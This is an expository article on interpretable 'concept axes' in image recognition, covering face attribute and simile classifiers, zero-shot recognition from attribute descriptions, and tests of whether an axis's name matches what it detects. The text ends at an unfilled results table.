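# Named Concepts as Axes in Image Recognition, from Attribute Classifiers to Concept Whitening

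## What a concept axis is, and three tests of its name

In image recognition, a concept axis is a number that a program computes from a picture and that is named after something people can see, such as "striped", "has wheels" or "smiling". A high value should mean that the picture shows stripes, wheels or a smile. Most image-recognition programs compute thousands of intermediate numbers before giving a picture a label such as "zebra" or "bus", and few of those numbers have names. Since about 2007, researchers have tried to build programs in which some of them have names.

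Researchers have named axes for different reasons. Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009), in *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, wanted a program that could report something useful about an object from an unfamiliar class, such as that it is hairy and has four legs. Such properties, which many classes of object can share, are called attributes. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, wanted to see what a neural network computes before it produces an answer. They used the broader term "concept", which covers any property or object that people can name and collect example pictures of. Both projects depend on the names being right. If a number named "wheel" actually tracks metal, descriptions and explanations that rely on it will be false.

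### From a picture to a list of numbers

A digital picture is a list of numbers giving the brightness of red, green and blue at each point. It is hard to recognize objects directly from these numbers. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may differ at almost every point, while photographs of a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose, against similar backgrounds, may hardly differ at all. So a program first turns the brightness values into features, which are numbers that depend on what matters for the task and change little with pose, lighting or position.

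For decades engineers designed features by hand. The program of Farhadi and colleagues measured colour, texture, edge directions and the shapes in small patches inside a box around the object. It matched each colour to the nearest of 128 typical colours, each texture to the nearest of 256 typical textures and each patch to the nearest of 1,000 typical patches, sorted the edges into eight orientations, and counted how often each type occurred. It did this for the whole box and again for each of six cells within it, since wheels, for example, tend to be near the bottom. This produced 9,751 numbers per object. An engineer could look up what each number was a count of, but none was a count of wheels.

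A neural network learns its features instead. It is a stack of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. During training, the network processes labelled pictures, and a program measures the error in its outputs and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces that error. Nobody decides what a middle layer should compute. According to LeCun and colleagues, the first layer typically comes to respond to edges, the second to arrangements of edges, and the third to combinations that match parts of familiar objects.

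Convolutional networks, the type on which most research into concept axes in trained networks has relied, form their weighted sums locally. Each layer slides small grids of weights, its filters, across the picture. For a greyscale picture X and a filter F, the output at position (i, j), in the form that *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) gives, is

Y(i, j) = σ( Σ F(u, v) · X(i + u − 1, j + v − 1) + b )

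where the sum runs over all positions (u, v) in the filter, b is a constant that the network learns, and σ is the non-linear function, often one that simply replaces negative values with zero. The grid of outputs Y is a feature map: it records where in the picture the filter's pattern occurs, and how strongly. A layer has many filters and stacks up their maps, and each map in the stack is one channel. The filters of the next layer reach across all the channels below them, which is how deeper layers can respond to combinations of simpler patterns.

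A feature map holds a value for every position, but an axis needs one value for the whole picture. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of reducing the map to a single value. Averaging suits colours and textures, which spread across a picture, while taking the maximum suits objects, which usually occupy one spot. They chose a compromise that takes the largest value in each small block of the map and then averages those values. After this step, a layer with 512 channels turns every picture into a list of 512 numbers.

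### Axes, directions and how to read a concept from them

Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, a list of 512 numbers fixes a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's latent space. Each axis of that space corresponds to one number in the list. A direction is any weighted combination of axes, such as half of axis 1 plus half of axis 2 minus a little of axis 3. This includes the axes themselves, but most directions combine several of them.

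Researchers usually read a concept from a direction with a linear classifier. It multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights define the direction, and the threshold sets the position of a flat boundary that divides the space in two at right angles to that direction. To build a "striped" classifier, a researcher collects pictures with and without stripes and uses a program to find the weights that best separate them. Reading a single axis is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

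Researchers can grade such a number without choosing a threshold by using the AUC, or "area under the curve", where the curve plots hits against false alarms as the threshold moves. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen picture with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen picture without it, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means that pictures without the concept tend to score higher. Farhadi and colleagues chose this measure mainly because it does not depend on how common the concept is.

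Suppose a layer has only two axes. In the sketch below, each + is a picture with stripes and each o is a picture without them.

```
axis 2
  |
  | o+
  |   o+
  |     o+
  |       o+
  |         o+
  |           o+
  |             o+
  |               o+
  +----------------------- axis 1
```

On axis 2 the two groups have exactly the same values, since every row holds one of each, and the AUC is 0.5. On axis 1 each striped picture lies slightly to the right of its neighbour, but the groups overlap almost completely. The striped picture scores higher in 36 of the 64 possible pairs, an AUC of 0.56. The sum of the two axes, however, is higher for every + than for any o, so the concept can be read perfectly along a diagonal, even though anyone who inspected the axes one at a time would conclude that this layer holds almost no information about stripes.

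*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) builds the same situation from two bell-shaped clouds of points, centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The clouds are long and thin and lie side by side, so they overlap on both axes but separate along the diagonal through their centres. The paper also gives a case in which no direction separates the groups. It corresponds to pictures with the concept lying at two opposite corners of a square and pictures without it at the other two. Each axis is useless on its own, but a curved boundary separates the groups easily. A layer can therefore hold full information about a concept that lies on none of its axes, or along no direction at all.

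Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested whether the axes of a trained network are special. They took pictures that the network had not seen in training and picked out those with the highest values on a single axis, then did the same along random directions. With handwritten digits, the top pictures on an axis shared some feature, such as a rounded lower stroke, but so did the top pictures along a random direction. Ordinary photographs gave a similar result. The researchers judged the likeness by eye, so the experiment cannot show whether axes or random directions better detect any particular concept. It did cast doubt on the assumption that training by itself sorts meanings onto separate axes.

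### The tests: detection, purity and use

Suppose a researcher nonetheless finds or makes an axis and names it "wheel". The researcher is then making several claims about the axis, and each can be false even if the others are true.

The most obvious part is detection, which means that pictures with wheels should score higher on the axis than pictures without them. The AUC measures this directly, provided that the test pictures were not used in training. A high AUC on street scenes may not hold for other kinds of pictures.

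Purity asks for more. A pure axis carries information about its own concept and about no other, so its value should not reveal whether the picture also shows metal, or a road. The common tool here is the correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together:

r = cov(A, B) / √( var(A) · var(B) )

Here cov is the covariance, the average product of the two numbers' deviations from their means, and var is the variance, the average squared deviation. The result runs from −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 to 1. It can mislead in two ways. First, concepts occur together, so even a flawless wheel axis would correlate with metal on pictures of traffic. A fair test needs pictures in which wheels or metal appear without the other. Second, the coefficient measures only straight-line relations, as Guyon and Elisseeff point out. If an axis takes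 the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and metal is present exactly when the value is not 0, the correlation is zero even though one can always tell from the value whether metal is present.

The word "purity" can also mislead. Chen and colleagues use it for an AUC that measures how well scores on an axis separate pictures of one concept from pictures of 79 other concepts. The AUC mainly measures detection, and it reveals an unwanted response only when that response makes some of the other pictures score higher than pictures of the concept.

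An axis could pass both of these tests and still not affect the program's answers, because the later layers give it no weight. The test of use therefore checks whether the later layers use the axis, and whether they use it as the concept it is named after. Chen and colleagues measure the first part by shuffling one axis's values at random among the test pictures and dividing the network's new error by its old error. A ratio near 1 means that the network did not need the axis. In their network, the "airplane" axis mattered for recognising airfields but not bedrooms. Shuffling cannot show what the network used the axis as, because it removes all the information the axis carries, including any unrelated to the concept. A closer check is an intervention, where the researcher sets the value by hand and observes whether the output changes as it should if the concept had appeared or disappeared.

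Faithfulness is the general term for agreement between an axis's name and what the axis detects, carries and does. An axis can pass one test and fail another, so the term means little unless the writer specifies which test.

### A wheel axis that responds to metal

The tests can give very different results. Suppose the "wheel" axis has the value 1 whenever a picture shows a lot of metal and 0 otherwise, and we try it on a hundred street scenes and a hundred farmyard scenes. Half the scenes in each set contain wheels.

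| Pictures | Wheels and metal | Wheels, no metal | Metal, no wheels | Neither | AUC for "wheel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 48 (cars, buses) | 2 (wooden handcarts) | 4 (railings) | 46 | 0.94 |
| Farmyard | 10 (tractors) | 40 (wooden carts) | 25 (gates, churns) | 25 | 0.35 |

In the street scenes, the axis easily passes the detection test. Wheels and metal have a correlation of 0.88 there, and only six of the hundred pictures contain one without the other, so a tester who looked only at the AUC would have little reason for suspicion. The purity test depends on those six pictures. Among street scenes with wheels, the axis separates cars from handcarts without error, which a wheel axis should not do, and among scenes with metal, wheels make no difference to its value. In the farmyard scenes, where wheels and metal have a slight negative correlation, the same axis detects wheels worse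 than chance.

Suppose a later layer uses this axis to tell steel bridges from stone ones. Shuffling the axis's values would raise the error, and a researcher who trusted the name would report that the network recognises steel bridges by their wheels. The axis is useful to the network, but its name is wrong. Farhadi and colleagues described the same problem, with wooden carriages in place of the carts, and measured it on real photographs.

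### The mechanisms in order of date

- 2007: Ferrari and Zisserman train a program to find simple colour and texture attributes, using pictures from image search.
- 2009: separate classifiers score the attributes of a face, and simile classifiers score how much one region of it resembles the same region of a particular reference person.
- 2009: Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, and also Farhadi and colleagues, assign pictures to classes from attribute descriptions alone, with no training pictures of those classes (zero-shot recognition).
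- 2014: Zhou and colleagues look for single units in trained networks that respond to nameable objects.
- 2018: Kim and colleagues fit directions for chosen concepts to networks already trained.
- 2020: concept bottleneck models predict named concepts first and then the label from those predictions alone.
- 2020: concept whitening removes the correlations between a layer's axes and rotates them so that chosen axes point at named concepts.
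- 2021 to 2026: researchers study leakage, the information in a concept's value beyond the concept itself, and develop other ways to decorrelate or rotate the axes.

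## Attribute and simile classifiers for faces

The earliest programs with named numbers used one detector per name, and their builders trained each detector separately. In 2007 Ferrari and Zisserman, in *Learning Visual Attributes*, trained detectors for colours and patterns on the results of a web image search. For "red" they took the 14 pictures on Google's first page of results. Depending on the colour, between 21% and 36% of such pictures had nothing to do with it, and most of the area in the pictures for "red" was white. A program that looked only for what these pictures share would have learned white. Ferrari and Zisserman therefore chose the model M with the highest ratio

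p(I₊ | M) / p(I₋ | M)

where I₊ stands for the pictures found under the name and I₋ for the pictures found under other colours. White is common in both sets, so it does not raise the ratio, and red does. The negative pictures thus do as much as the positive ones to fix what a name stands for. Stripes needed a richer model, which came to describe them as pairs of long, fairly straight regions lying side by side, nearly parallel, in any two colours.

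*FaceTracer* (Kumar, Belhumeur and Nayar, 2008) describes a search engine for 3.1 million faces from the internet. It answered queries such as "men with mustaches" using ten attributes that classifiers had scored in advance. The age classifier had the highest error rate, 16.65%, which the researchers attributed to labellers disagreeing about the age categories. Another attribute, whether the picture was taken indoors or outdoors, is not a property of the face, but its classifier was right for about 88% of pictures from the cropped face alone, presumably because of the light on the skin.

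A year later, in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues applied such scores to a different task, deciding whether two pictures show the same person. Existing programs confused men with women and young people with old ones, and a small change in pose or lighting could make them mistake two pictures of one person for pictures of two people. Scores for gender, age or eyebrow shape should vary less with pose and lighting, so Kumar and colleagues compared those scores instead of the pictures.

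### One classifier for each attribute

The program first runs a commercial face detector, which also locates reference points such as the corners of the eyes, and warps the picture so that these points land in standard places. It then computes low-level features, each defined by four choices: a region of the face, a kind of pixel data (colours or edge directions, for example), a way of correcting for lighting, and a way of summarising the values. In *FaceTracer*, whose method the new program follows, these choices give 450 possible features. The first feature *FaceTracer* selected for hair colour was the mean and variance of the uncorrected red, green and blue values in the hair region.

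Most of these features are irrelevant to any one attribute and would only make its classifier less accurate, so Kumar and colleagues selected features greedily. The training program tries each feature alone and keeps the one that gives the fewest errors. It then repeatedly adds the remaining feature that gives the best result, up to a total of six. This takes little computation, but it can miss two features that are informative only together, like the two axes in the example from Guyon and Elisseeff.

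A support vector machine (SVM) then learns to separate faces with the attribute from faces without it. An SVM places its boundary so as to leave the widest possible gap between the two groups. With the kernel used here, the radial basis function or RBF, its score for a face with features x is

C(x) = Σ wⱼ · exp(−γ‖x − xⱼ‖²) + b

Each xⱼ is a training face close to the boundary, and its weight wⱼ is positive if the face has the attribute and negative if it doesn't. The constant γ sets how quickly a training face's influence falls with distance. The boundary can curve, so an attribute need not lie along any direction of the low-level features. Each attribute's score becomes an axis in a new space, so 65 attributes give 65 dimensions, each named in advance.

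Each classifier needed at least 500 positive and 500 negative examples. Kumar and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, to mark the faces that showed a given attribute. Three workers saw each face, and the researchers kept a label only if all three agreed. They collected over 125,000 such labels in a month for less than $5,000.

Accuracy on faces held out from training varied widely across the 65 attributes, from 64.49% for "wavy hair" to 95.50% for "color photo". "Smiling" reached 95.33%, but "round jaw" only 66.99% and "male" only 81.22%. In *FaceTracer*, the gender classifier had been about 91% accurate, but on faces that all looked almost straight at the camera.

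The attributes also overlap. "Teeth visible" and "teeth not visible" are separate attributes whose classifiers have the same accuracy to two decimals, and three more attributes describe the mouth as closed, partially open or wide open. Axes that overlap this much are unlikely to pass a purity test. This did not matter much for verification, since the aim was to have as many clues as possible.

### Labels that rest on opinion

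One of the 65 attributes is "attractive woman", which the classifier predicts with 81.13% accuracy. A closer look at a picture can show that three workers all overlooked a pair of glasses, but no such check exists for their judgments of attractiveness. The accuracy figure therefore measures how well the classifier predicts a shared taste, and only on faces where all three workers agreed.

A later experiment suggests how many faces that rule would leave out. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 1,000 faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled with 40 attributes, many of them also used in 2009. The two people disagreed about "attractive" on 377 faces and about eyeglasses on three. In all three, the glasses were on top of the head.

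Such figures can be used to estimate how often three people would agree. When three people split two against one, two of the three possible pairs disagree. So if pairs disagree on a share d of the faces, groups of three split on 1.5 × d of them.

| Attribute | Accuracy of the 2009 classifier | Faces in 1,000 on which two annotators disagreed | Estimated share on which three would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
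| Eyeglasses | 91.56% | 3 | over 99% |
| Male | 81.22% | 23 | 97% |
| Smiling | 95.33% | 141 | 79% |
| Wavy hair | 64.49% | 299 | 55% |
| Attractive (2009: "attractive woman") | 81.13% | 377 | 43% |
| Oval face | 70.26% | 466 | 30% |
| High cheekbones | 84.70% | 512 | 23% |

Three people tossing coins would all agree 25% of the time, so the two annotators had no shared idea of high cheekbones. The 2009 workers saw different photographs, and a few labelled examples beforehand, so they may have agreed more often. Even so, the table shows that a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how clear its concept is. People hardly ever disagree about "male", yet the "male" classifier was wrong on almost a fifth of the faces, a higher error rate than the classifier for high cheekbones had.

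The CelebA labels suggest that a classifier can do well on a word people apply inconsistently by learning the rule its labellers followed. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the collection, and the supplied labels for "high cheekbones" contradicted each other in only 343 of them. The labelling company had evidently followed a fairly steady rule, though not one that two outsiders would infer from the name. Similarly, *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) reports that a modern network is 80.32% accurate on CelebA's "attractive" label, whereas the two annotators of Wu and colleagues agreed on about 62% of faces. The network has probably learned the taste of whoever labelled the set. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) classes "attractive" as subjective for this reason, along with "oval face", "big nose" and seven other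 CelebA attributes.

### Similes for features that have no name

People can recognise a friend's mouth without being able to describe it. Kumar and colleagues reasoned that many clues to identity are similarly hard to describe, and that no list of attributes would capture them. They therefore added simile classifiers, which describe part of a face by comparing it with a particular person's, as in "a mouth like Barack Obama's" or "a nose like Owen Wilson's".

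The researchers chose 60 reference people, eight regions of the face and six types of low-level feature, and trained one classifier for each combination, 2,880 in total. For example, to train a classifier for one person's eyes, they used up to 600 pictures of those eyes as positive examples and up to ten times as many pictures of other people's eyes as negative examples. Varied pictures matter because a classifier trained on a single photograph might respond to its lighting.

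Training the simile classifiers required knowing who was in each picture, but no trait labels. The pictures came from PubFig, a collection of images of public figures that the team assembled for this work. Columbia University lists it at 58,797 images of 200 people. None of the 60 reference people appears in the test sets.

The name of a simile axis suggests more than its classifier was trained to measure. The classifier learned to decide whether a pair of eyes, for example, belongs to reference person 1. For a stranger the correct answer is always no, and the program treats a weaker no as a closer resemblance. Training never compares this score with people's judgments of resemblance.

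### Comparing two faces

The program now has a list of trait scores for each of the two pictures, which Kumar and colleagues describe as lying between −1 and 1. Let a be the first face's score on some trait and b the second's. For each trait the program computes two numbers and multiplies both by a weight:

p = ( |a − b| , a · b ) × g( (a + b) / 2 )

where g(x) = exp(−x²/2) / √(2π) is the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The difference should be small if the pictures show the same person. The product is positive when both scores fall on the same side of the classifier's boundary and negative when they fall on opposite sides. Kumar and colleagues added the weight because an SVM is trained to separate examples at its boundary, so that differences between scores near 0 mean more than differences between extreme ones.

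Suppose the trait is "eyeglasses" and the first face scores 0.8. The second face may score 0.6 or −0.6:

| Scores | Difference | Product | Average | Weight | Result p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.7 | 0.312 | (0.062, 0.150) |
| 0.8 and −0.6 | 1.4 | −0.48 | 0.1 | 0.397 | (0.556, −0.191) |

In the second case the weighted difference is about nine times as large, and the product has changed sign. Most of the increase comes from the scores rather than the weight, which only varies from 0.242 to 0.399 for scores between −1 and 1. The weight depends on the average of the two scores, so a pair such as 0.9 and −0.9 gets the full weight although neither score is near 0. In practice, leaving out the weight, the difference or the product changed accuracy by no more than 1%.

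The results for all traits form one list, with 130 numbers for the 65 attributes. A final SVM, again with an RBF kernel, learns from pairs of faces of known identity to classify each list as "same person" or "different people".

### Results on Labeled Faces in the Wild

The main test was Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a benchmark of 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people. Programs have to decide whether the two photographs in each of 6,000 pairs show the same person, and no person in a test pair may appear in the training pairs. Kumar and colleagues also asked ten people the same question about each pair, in three versions: the whole picture, only the face, and only what surrounds the face.

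| Judge | Accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 83.62% | 16.38% |
| Similes | 84.14% | 15.86% |
| Attributes and similes | 85.29% | 14.71% |
| People, whole picture | 99.20% | 0.80% |
| People, face only | 97.53% | 2.47% |
| People, surroundings only | 94.27% | 5.73% |

Kumar and colleagues report that the combined result cut error by 31.68% in relative terms. This implies that the best earlier program had an error of about 21.5%, and that accuracy rose by about seven percentage points. Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues, who help maintain the benchmark, lower the combined accuracy to 84.52% in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, their survey of work on it, because Kumar's team made a mistake in computing accuracy. With that correction, the relative cut in error is about 28%.

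The difference between attributes and similes is too small to rank them, since accuracy varied by more than a percentage point from one part of the test to another. Learned-Miller and colleagues point out that the people tested had an unfair advantage, because many LFW faces belong to celebrities they had seen before. People did so well with the face blacked out because two photographs of one person often show the same event, with the same clothes and background. Kumar and colleagues therefore hid everything outside the face from their own program.

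PubFig was meant to be harder, with more varied sources and many more pictures of each person. Columbia University reports that the attribute classifiers reached 78.65% accuracy on 20,000 pairs drawn from the 140 people not used for the simile classifiers.

### What the scores explain about a decision

When the program rejects a pair, a user can list the traits on which the two faces differ. Kumar and colleagues show this for two photographs of the actress Halle Berry. The photographs' scores differ on "flash" and "shiny skin" and agree on the other traits shown. Such a list is useful because the final classifier's only inputs are these trait scores and six numbers that describe head pose and image quality.

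But the list does not show how much each trait counted. The final SVM compares a new pair with stored training pairs, and its measure of similarity is a product over all the numbers in the two lists p and q:

exp( −γ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² ) = Π exp( −γ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² )

Changing the "eyebrow thickness" score alters one factor of each product, and the effect on the decision depends on all the other factors. A linear classifier's fixed weights would show how much each trait counts. Here, a researcher has to change the eyebrow score and observe the effect, and the result applies only to that pair of faces. With similes included, the list has 5,890 numbers, most of which measure things like how closely a nose resembles that of reference person 37.

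Good verification also doesn't show that the names are right, because any score helps if it stays steady across pictures of one person and differs between people. A "wavy hair" score that tracked the shape of the hairline, much as the "wheel" axis tracked metal, would work just as well. The simile classifiers did as well as the attribute classifiers, though no one had checked what their scores meant.

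A classifier's score for a plainly named trait can also depend on something else. In *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025) tested a current gender classifier, InsightFace, on artificial faces. It correctly classified 94.6% of the women generated as "attractive" and 73.0% of those generated as "unattractive". The researchers suggest that missing make-up may account for part of the gap, in which case the "gender" score partly measures make-up.

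### Learned features without names

Attributes remained useful for other tasks, such as recognising classes from descriptions alone, but other methods soon outperformed them in face verification. By 2013 the best programs combined tens of thousands of hand-designed measurements, and one of them reached 95.17% on LFW. Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *DeepFace*, used a 3D model to turn each face to the front and fed the result to a deep network with more than 120 million weights. They trained the network to tell apart 4,030 people in 4.4 million Facebook photographs, and used the values in its second-to-last layer as the description of a face. A combination of several such networks scored 97.35%, just short of the 97.53% that Kumar and colleagues had measured for people who saw only the face. A version without alignment scored 87.9%, more than attribute and simile classifiers had scored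 when used together.

DeepFace resembles the simile classifiers more than the attribute classifiers. Like the simile classifiers, it learns from identities alone and describes a new person with features trained to tell other people apart. It was trained on far more people and learned its features directly from pixels, whereas the simile classifiers selected theirs from a fixed set. Unlike the simile classifiers' outputs, DeepFace's features have no labels, although researchers later found single units in deep face networks that respond to particular attributes.

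Kim, Jain and Liu (2025) report in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* that accuracy on LFW has since reached 99.83%. They call the features of networks this accurate "highly discriminative but opaque", because a network combines scars, expression, age and everything else visible into one list of numbers, so it is hard to tell which attributes produced a match.

Some researchers now try to have models explain face-matching decisions in words. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) reports that general-purpose models, among them GPT-4o, were used to explain the decisions of a face-matching network called AdaFace. GPT-4o pointed to eyebrow shape, the bridge of the nose and the jawline, in much the same vocabulary as in 2009. In some cases it also corrected AdaFace's mistakes, so its reasons in those cases cannot have been AdaFace's. In *VerLM*, Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues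 (2026) trained a single model both to judge a pair of faces and to explain the judgement. This removes the need for a separate model to do the explaining, but a model can learn to write a plausible explanation without basing its decision on the features it mentions. The 2009 program, by contrast, used a number for "eyebrow thickness" as one of the inputs to its decision.

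## Recognising unseen classes from attribute descriptions

Kumar and colleagues used attributes to compare two faces. In the same year, *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used them to recognise animals that did not appear in its training pictures. There are tens of thousands of kinds of object, and people have collected labelled pictures of only a few, but they can describe many more. Someone who has never photographed a giant panda can still say that it is furry, is black and white, and eats bamboo. If a program has learned to detect such attributes on other animals, it can use the description in place of training pictures. Researchers call this zero-shot recognition.

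Attribute names matter more in zero-shot recognition than in face verification, where a misnamed score could work just as well. In zero-shot recognition, a person lists spots as an attribute of leopards, and the program uses the name alone to find the matching score. If the score called "spots" tracks something that leopards lack, an accurate description will make the program less likely to identify a leopard correctly.

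### Fifty animals and 85 attributes

The descriptions came from psychology research by Osherson and colleagues (1991) and Kemp and colleagues (2006), according to ISTA's download page for the data, *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009). Their table records how strongly people associate 85 attributes with 50 animals. The attributes include colours, body parts, habits and habitats. Lampert and colleagues gathered 30,475 pictures of the same 50 animals for their Animals with Attributes dataset. They trained on 40 of the animals and tested on the other 10.

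Each animal has a unique signature, which is its row in the table with every entry reduced to yes or no. Describing classes takes 4,250 judgments (50 animals by 85 attributes), whereas labelling every picture would take about 2.6 million. But it also makes the training labels crude, because every tiger picture counts as an example of "paws" even if long grass hides them. And since a photograph rarely shows an animal's diet, a detector for a diet has to rely on something visible that goes with it.

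### Direct attribute prediction

Lampert and colleagues proposed two ways of getting from a picture to an unseen class. In direct attribute prediction (DAP), the program trains one classifier per attribute on the known animals. For a new picture x, classifier m gives the probability p(aₘ | x) that attribute m is present. DAP treats the attributes as independent, so the probability of a whole combination a = (a₁, …, a_M) is a product:

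p(a | x) = Π p(aₘ | x)

Next, DAP assumes that every member of a class z has exactly the signature aᶻ from the table. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the class given a combination of attributes is then

p(z | a) = p(z) / p(aᶻ) if a = aᶻ, and 0 otherwise

To get the probability of the class given the picture, the program has to add up p(z | a) · p(a | x) over all possible combinations. Only the combination that matches the signature contributes anything:

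p(z | x) = ( p(z) / p(aᶻ) ) · Π p(aₘᶻ | x)

Lampert and colleagues had no reason to expect one unseen class more than another, so they dropped p(z). They also replaced p(aᶻ) with a product of the separate attribute priors, each estimated from how common the attribute is among the known classes. The program therefore picks the class with the highest value of

Π p(aₘᶻ | x) / p(aₘᶻ)

If the signature lists an attribute as absent, the factor is the detector's probability of absence divided by the prior probability of absence. Dividing by the prior stops common attributes from counting for too much. If 90% of known animals have tails and the detector gives "tail" a probability of 0.9, the factor is 1 and the tail makes no difference.

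In an example with three attributes, each with a prior of 0.5, the detectors give 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for a picture. Class A has the signature (1, 1, 0) and class B has (1, 0, 1).

| Attribute | Detector output | Factor for class A | Factor for class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 | 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 | 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 | 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 |
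| Product | | 3.024 | 0.864 |

Class A wins by 3.5 to 1. Both classes have the first attribute, so it has no influence, even though its detector is the most confident.

Now suppose the table lists the second attribute twice under different names, as it might with "furry" and "hairy". The duplicate's detector also gives 0.7, and the odds rise to about 8.2 to 1. If A and B are the only candidates, the program's confidence in A goes from 78% to 89% with no new evidence. A duplicate can also change the answer. If the third detector had given 0.65, A would have won by about 1.26 to 1 without duplicates, but listing the third attribute twice would have made B win by about 1.5 to 1.

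Akata, Perronnin and colleagues showed in *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* (2015) that real attributes overlap in this way. They compressed the 85 attributes of the animal table into 25 weighted combinations. The accuracy of their recognition program fell by less than two percentage points with one set of image features, and by about three and a half with a richer set.

DAP can do much better with fewer attributes. *Improving Generalization via Attribute Selection on Out-of-the-box Data* (2019) reports an average accuracy of 46.23% with all the attributes, 71.88% with a selected 20 and 31.32% with the remaining ones. With the full list, DAP labelled most sea animals as blue whales and recognised only 1.6% of the dolphins. With the selected attributes, it recognised 72.7% of the dolphins. A good selection also leaves out attributes that the program detects badly, so the improvement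 does not show how much the independence assumption alone lowers accuracy.

### Indirect attribute prediction

In the second method, indirect attribute prediction (IAP), the program never trains a detector for an attribute. It trains an ordinary classifier for the K known classes and works out the attributes from its answers:

p(aₘ | x) = Σ p(aₘ | yₖ) · p(yₖ | x)

Here p(yₖ | x) is the probability that the picture shows known class k, and p(aₘ | yₖ) comes from the table. The program then compares the results with the signatures of the unseen classes, as in DAP.

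Suppose a picture of a leopard gets probabilities of 0.6 for tiger, 0.3 for lion and 0.1 for dalmatian. Tigers have stripes, dalmatians have spots and lions have neither, so IAP gives "stripes" 0.6 and "spots" 0.1. The "spots" value can be low even when the leopard's spots are clearly visible, because it measures only resemblance to known animals that have spots. The simile classifiers similarly described a stranger's nose by its resemblance to the noses of reference people.

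In the first tests, DAP reached 40.5% accuracy on the ten unseen animals and IAP reached 27.8%, according to Gao's (2016) university course presentation on the paper. Guessing would give 10%, and an ordinary classifier trained on labelled pictures reached 65.9%. Using only descriptions of the animals, DAP therefore achieved a little over half of the ordinary classifier's improvement over guessing.

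The gap between the two methods later almost disappeared. Lampert and colleagues published a longer version, *Attribute-based classification for zero-shot learning of object categories* (2013), and *Zero-Shot Object Recognition System based on Topic Model* (2014) quotes the later figures as 41.4% for DAP and 42.2% for IAP. The formula for IAP had not changed, so its poor first result must have had more to do with the classifier or the features than with the indirect method itself.

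### Degrees of an attribute, and detectors that make mistakes

A yes-or-no signature discards much of what people know about a class. Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Relative Attributes*, replaced it with comparisons such as "bears are furrier than giraffes but less furry than rabbits". Highways and inner cities are both "not natural" in a yes-or-no table of outdoor scenes, but the comparisons rank highways as more natural than inner cities and less natural than coasts.

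For each attribute m, the program learns a ranking function rₘ(x) = wₘ · x, a weighted sum of the picture's features. It chooses weights so that, as far as possible, rₘ(xᵢ) exceeds rₘ(xⱼ) by a clear margin whenever picture i should show more of the attribute than picture j. A high rank for smiling should therefore mean a broad smile. A high score from an ordinary attribute classifier need not, because the classifier only has to put pictures on the correct side of a boundary, and their order beyond it is arbitrary.

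Every picture then becomes a list of ranks, and the program models each known class as a normal distribution over these ranks. For an unseen class, such as bears, it estimates the distribution from the description. If the description puts bears between giraffes and rabbits in furriness, the program sets the bear mean on that axis halfway between the means of the other two. If the description gives only that bears are furrier than giraffes, the program sets the bear mean above the giraffe mean by the average distance between neighbouring classes. The spread of the bear distribution is the average spread of the known classes. The program assigns a new picture to the class, known or unseen, whose distribution makes it most probable.

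Parikh and Grauman tested the method on 2,688 pictures of eight types of scene and 800 pictures of eight people from PubFig, and found that it recognised unseen classes significantly better than yes-or-no attributes did. However, the comparisons apply to whole classes, so every picture of a bear counts as furrier than every picture of a giraffe, whatever the two pictures show.

A richer description does not help if the detectors are wrong. DAP uses the detectors' probabilities without correcting for their errors, although a detector that worked on known animals may fail on new ones. Jayaraman and Grauman (2014) built the detectors' error rates into the model. They used a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort pictures by a series of questions about attributes. Because there are no pictures of the unseen classes, the program builds the trees from the classes' signatures.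 It also uses statistics on each detector's errors, so that a tree can avoid an attribute that separates two animals perfectly in their signatures but that the program cannot detect. This method reached 43.01% on Animals with Attributes, a small gain over DAP.

### Scoring classes directly

Akata and colleagues objected to the order of the steps in DAP. Its classifiers learn to predict attributes, but the task is to predict classes, and good answers to the first problem need not combine into good answers to the second. Their alternative, attribute label embedding (ALE), trains everything for the final choice. It scores the match between picture x and class y as

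F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y)

where θ(x) is the list of image features, φ(y) is the class's row of attributes and W is a table of weights that the program learns. For a training picture of a zebra, every other class y incurs a penalty of

max( 0, 1 + F(x, y) − F(x, zebra) )

The penalty is zero only if the zebra score is ahead by at least 1. The program adjusts W to reduce these penalties, giving more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. To recognise an unseen class, it puts that class's row of attributes into the same formula.

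| Test | DAP | ALE |
|---|---|---|
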